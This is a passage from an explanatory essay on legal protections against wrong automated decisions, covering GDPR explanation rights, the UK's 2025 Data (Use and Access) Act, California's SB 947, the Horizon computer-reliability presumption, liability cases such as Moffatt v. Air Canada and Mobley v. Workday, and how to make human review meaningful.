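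A company can't withhold the entire explanation just because its method is a trade secret. If it believes some of the information is protected, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

An explanation of this kind would have helped the people in Arkansas who lost hours of home care and didn't know which answers had caused the cut. It helps less when the underlying fact is wrong, but the GDPR also lets people see the data held about them and have mistakes corrected, which is the closest legal equivalent to input correction. A European in Bismillah Bee's position, for example, could ask an agency to remove somebody else's car from her record.

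These rights can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court had already found, in a final decision in October 2019, that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, decided that the company had complied even though it had provided nothing new. CK had to sue again, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after her first victory. Few people would spend that long in court over a phone contract, even though the GDPR also allows them to claim compensation.

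### The UK's version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to general permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the new Act, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A claimant can therefore still get a person to look at a refusal, but only after the computer has made it.

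The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* improves on the EU's wording by defining a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone doesn't change the decision's legal status. Suppose a benefits official approves 300 computer-generated refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. If a court decides that this involvement isn't meaningful, each claimant is entitled to the safeguards. Otherwise, they lose these rights, although other rules for public bodies may still require a review.

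That gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. The government can also issue regulations that define which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and it could use them to set a demanding standard or to declare that a quick check is enough.

The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), address reviews that repeat the original mistake. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in reconsidering a decision must consider how far the new decision also relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. A second official who only runs the same profile again may therefore not count as meaningfully involved.

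In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO expects reviewers to understand the system and have real authority to override it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local authorities, similarly advises that reviews should be timely, meaningful and competent.

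### California's law on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss people. The law applies from 1 July 2027 to most private and public employers.

If the system's output is the main basis for a decision, the employer must do the following:

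1. Direct a person to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
2. Discard the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
3. Tell the employee in writing, at the time of the decision, that the employer relied mainly on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result.
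4. Give the employee a contact person and, on request, a description of the employee's own data that the system used.

The law doesn't give the employee a right of appeal. She can ask for more information, but the employer doesn't have to reconsider the decision if her answer shows it was wrong. The law also excludes databases from its definition of an automated decision system. An employer who dismisses someone because of a false entry in an attendance database, without any scoring or recommendation, might therefore not have to follow these steps.

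Enforcement is limited. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act against an employer, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows that early drafts let workers sue for damages. Legislators removed the right to sue before they passed the bill. They also replaced a right to a copy of the past year's data with a right to a description of that data.

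According to the National Law Review, employees can't use California's SB 947 to recover lost wages or compensation for distress, but they may still be able to sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties under another California law. The article also says the law excludes gig workers. The final text doesn't say so directly, but legislators changed "worker" to "employee" and dropped most references to deactivation, the usual term for an app cutting off a driver. A collective agreement can waive the law if it includes other protection from management by algorithm.

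SB 947 is stronger on the burden of proof. Once someone shows in an enforcement case that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. This makes sense because the employer, not the worker, holds the system's records.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English courts presume that a computer was working properly, so anyone who disputes its records must produce evidence that it wasn't. This presumption helped the Post Office convict sub-postmasters using figures from its Horizon accounting system. Until Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records.

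The presumption saves courts a lot of work. Without it, a bank might need an expert witness to prove every entry in a customer's statement, even entries nobody had reason to doubt. But people who dispute a record often need the other side's error logs to show a fault, and they may not know what to ask for. If a judge sees no evidence of a fault, the system may be reliable, or its owner may have withheld the evidence.

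A computer that works properly nearly all the time can also be wrong in the case before the court. If accounting software records 99.99% of transactions correctly, a branch that makes 50,000 transactions a year will have about five errors a year on average, and any of them could create a shortfall. Evidence that the software is generally reliable therefore doesn't show that a particular shortfall is real.

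A better rule could keep the presumption for undisputed records but require the system's owner to disclose known faults, error logs and software changes once someone raises a specific objection. The owner would then have to show that none of these explained the disputed record. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether and how to change the current rule for criminal cases.

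### Who is liable

A person who has already suffered harm may want money more than a review. The company responsible may then deny that it made the decision, claiming that software or some other person did.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow, as Montgomery (2026) recounts in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and held the airline liable. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in a dispute over a single airfare, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Its reasoning is still hard to fault, since a passenger can't claim anything from a chatbot.

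Workday, a company that sells hiring software, relies on the second defence. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He brought a class action against Workday. The company says that its software only evaluates qualifications and that employers choose whom to hire. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores.

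On 22 June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco let Mobley's case against Workday proceed. The company must answer claims that its tools broke disability and civil-rights law, partly by using gaps in applicants' work history as a sign of disability. The judge had earlier allowed the claim that a software company can share liability when an employer delegates part of its hiring to the company's tools.

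The June ruling doesn't establish that Workday discriminated against anyone. If Mobley wins, applicants will be able to sue the company whose software may have rejected them at dozens of employers, which would be much easier than suing each employer separately. A win would also give that company a strong reason to look for the mistake.

Discrimination law doesn't cover every wrong rejection. Suppose the software misreads the date on an engineer's certificate and rejects her because the certificate appears to have expired. Unless that error is connected to a protected characteristic such as disability, she probably has no claim like Mobley's. She may also never learn that software was involved, whereas the passenger in *Moffatt* knew what the chatbot had told him and could show that it was false.

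### When a signature becomes a formality

Laws that require a person to approve a decision can fail if the person can do little except approve. Montgomery calls this "agency without authority". Green's argument that human oversight can protect a bad system applies to these laws too.

SB 947 allows such a formality, because a reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data that the system used. Suppose a warehouse's software wrongly recommends dismissing 100 people in a year. In 60 cases, a faulty scanner recorded long breaks that nobody took. In the other 40, the scanner was right but the program added up the times wrongly. A manager who carefully recalculates every total from the scanner's log could catch those 40 errors, but he would confirm the other 60 because the log is wrong in those cases.

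A review of the same data can be useful. In Arkansas, a recalculation by hand helped to expose a programming mistake. But the person signing may honestly believe he has checked everything.

Lawmakers can specify what a reviewer has to do, instead of just requiring one to exist. A law could require an employer to consult at least one source that didn't feed the system, and to ask the employee for her account, before dismissing her. In the warehouse, a colleague's statement or the scanner's repair history might reveal the false breaks. SB 947 permits this kind of evidence, so requiring it would take only a small change to the wording.

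Reviewers also need enough time to use that evidence. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, an employer that dismisses 50 people a year needs about 17 hours to check every case, which is very little compared with the harm a wrongful dismissal does to someone. A bank with 100,000 loan applications would need more than 33,000 hours to check them all. The bank would do better to review every contested refusal and a random sample of the rest, since many people never object.

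Authority is harder to guarantee by law. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a manager can still make it clear that disagreement is unwelcome. SB 947 protects employees who assert their rights or help to enforce the law, though it doesn't clearly protect a reviewer who refuses to confirm that a colleague should lose her job.

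A regulator could test reviewers' independence by adding cases with known errors to the queue. If reviewers approve 18 out of 20 false accusations, the organisation can't reasonably claim that they are checking the system's work. The test should include mistakes that show up only in outside evidence, or it would measure only how well reviewers check the arithmetic. Someone would also have to remove the planted cases before they affected a real person.

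These duties would add cost and delay, and careful reviewers will still make mistakes. For minor, easily reversed decisions, a quick correction afterwards may be better than a thorough review beforehand. The case for strict duties is strongest when a wrong decision takes away someone's income, home or freedom, since a later correction can't fully undo the harm.

### Do these laws reduce wrong decisions?

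Article 14 and SB 947 do not apply yet, so no study can have measured their effect on the number of wrong decisions. The UK's new rules have been in force for only eight months. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, but no study seems to show whether it has led organisations to correct more mistakes.

The available evidence is mostly about whether organisations comply with the law. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft published with its guidance, reports that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so the legal requirement may not guarantee a real review. The assessment doesn't show how many people received a wrong decision as a result.

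California could learn more about the law's effect if it starts collecting data before July 2027. Officials could ask a group of employers to have independent investigators use witnesses and outside records to recheck a random sample of automated disciplinary decisions from before and after that date. Comparing any change in the results with the change at similar employers in another state would help separate that effect from improvements in the software.
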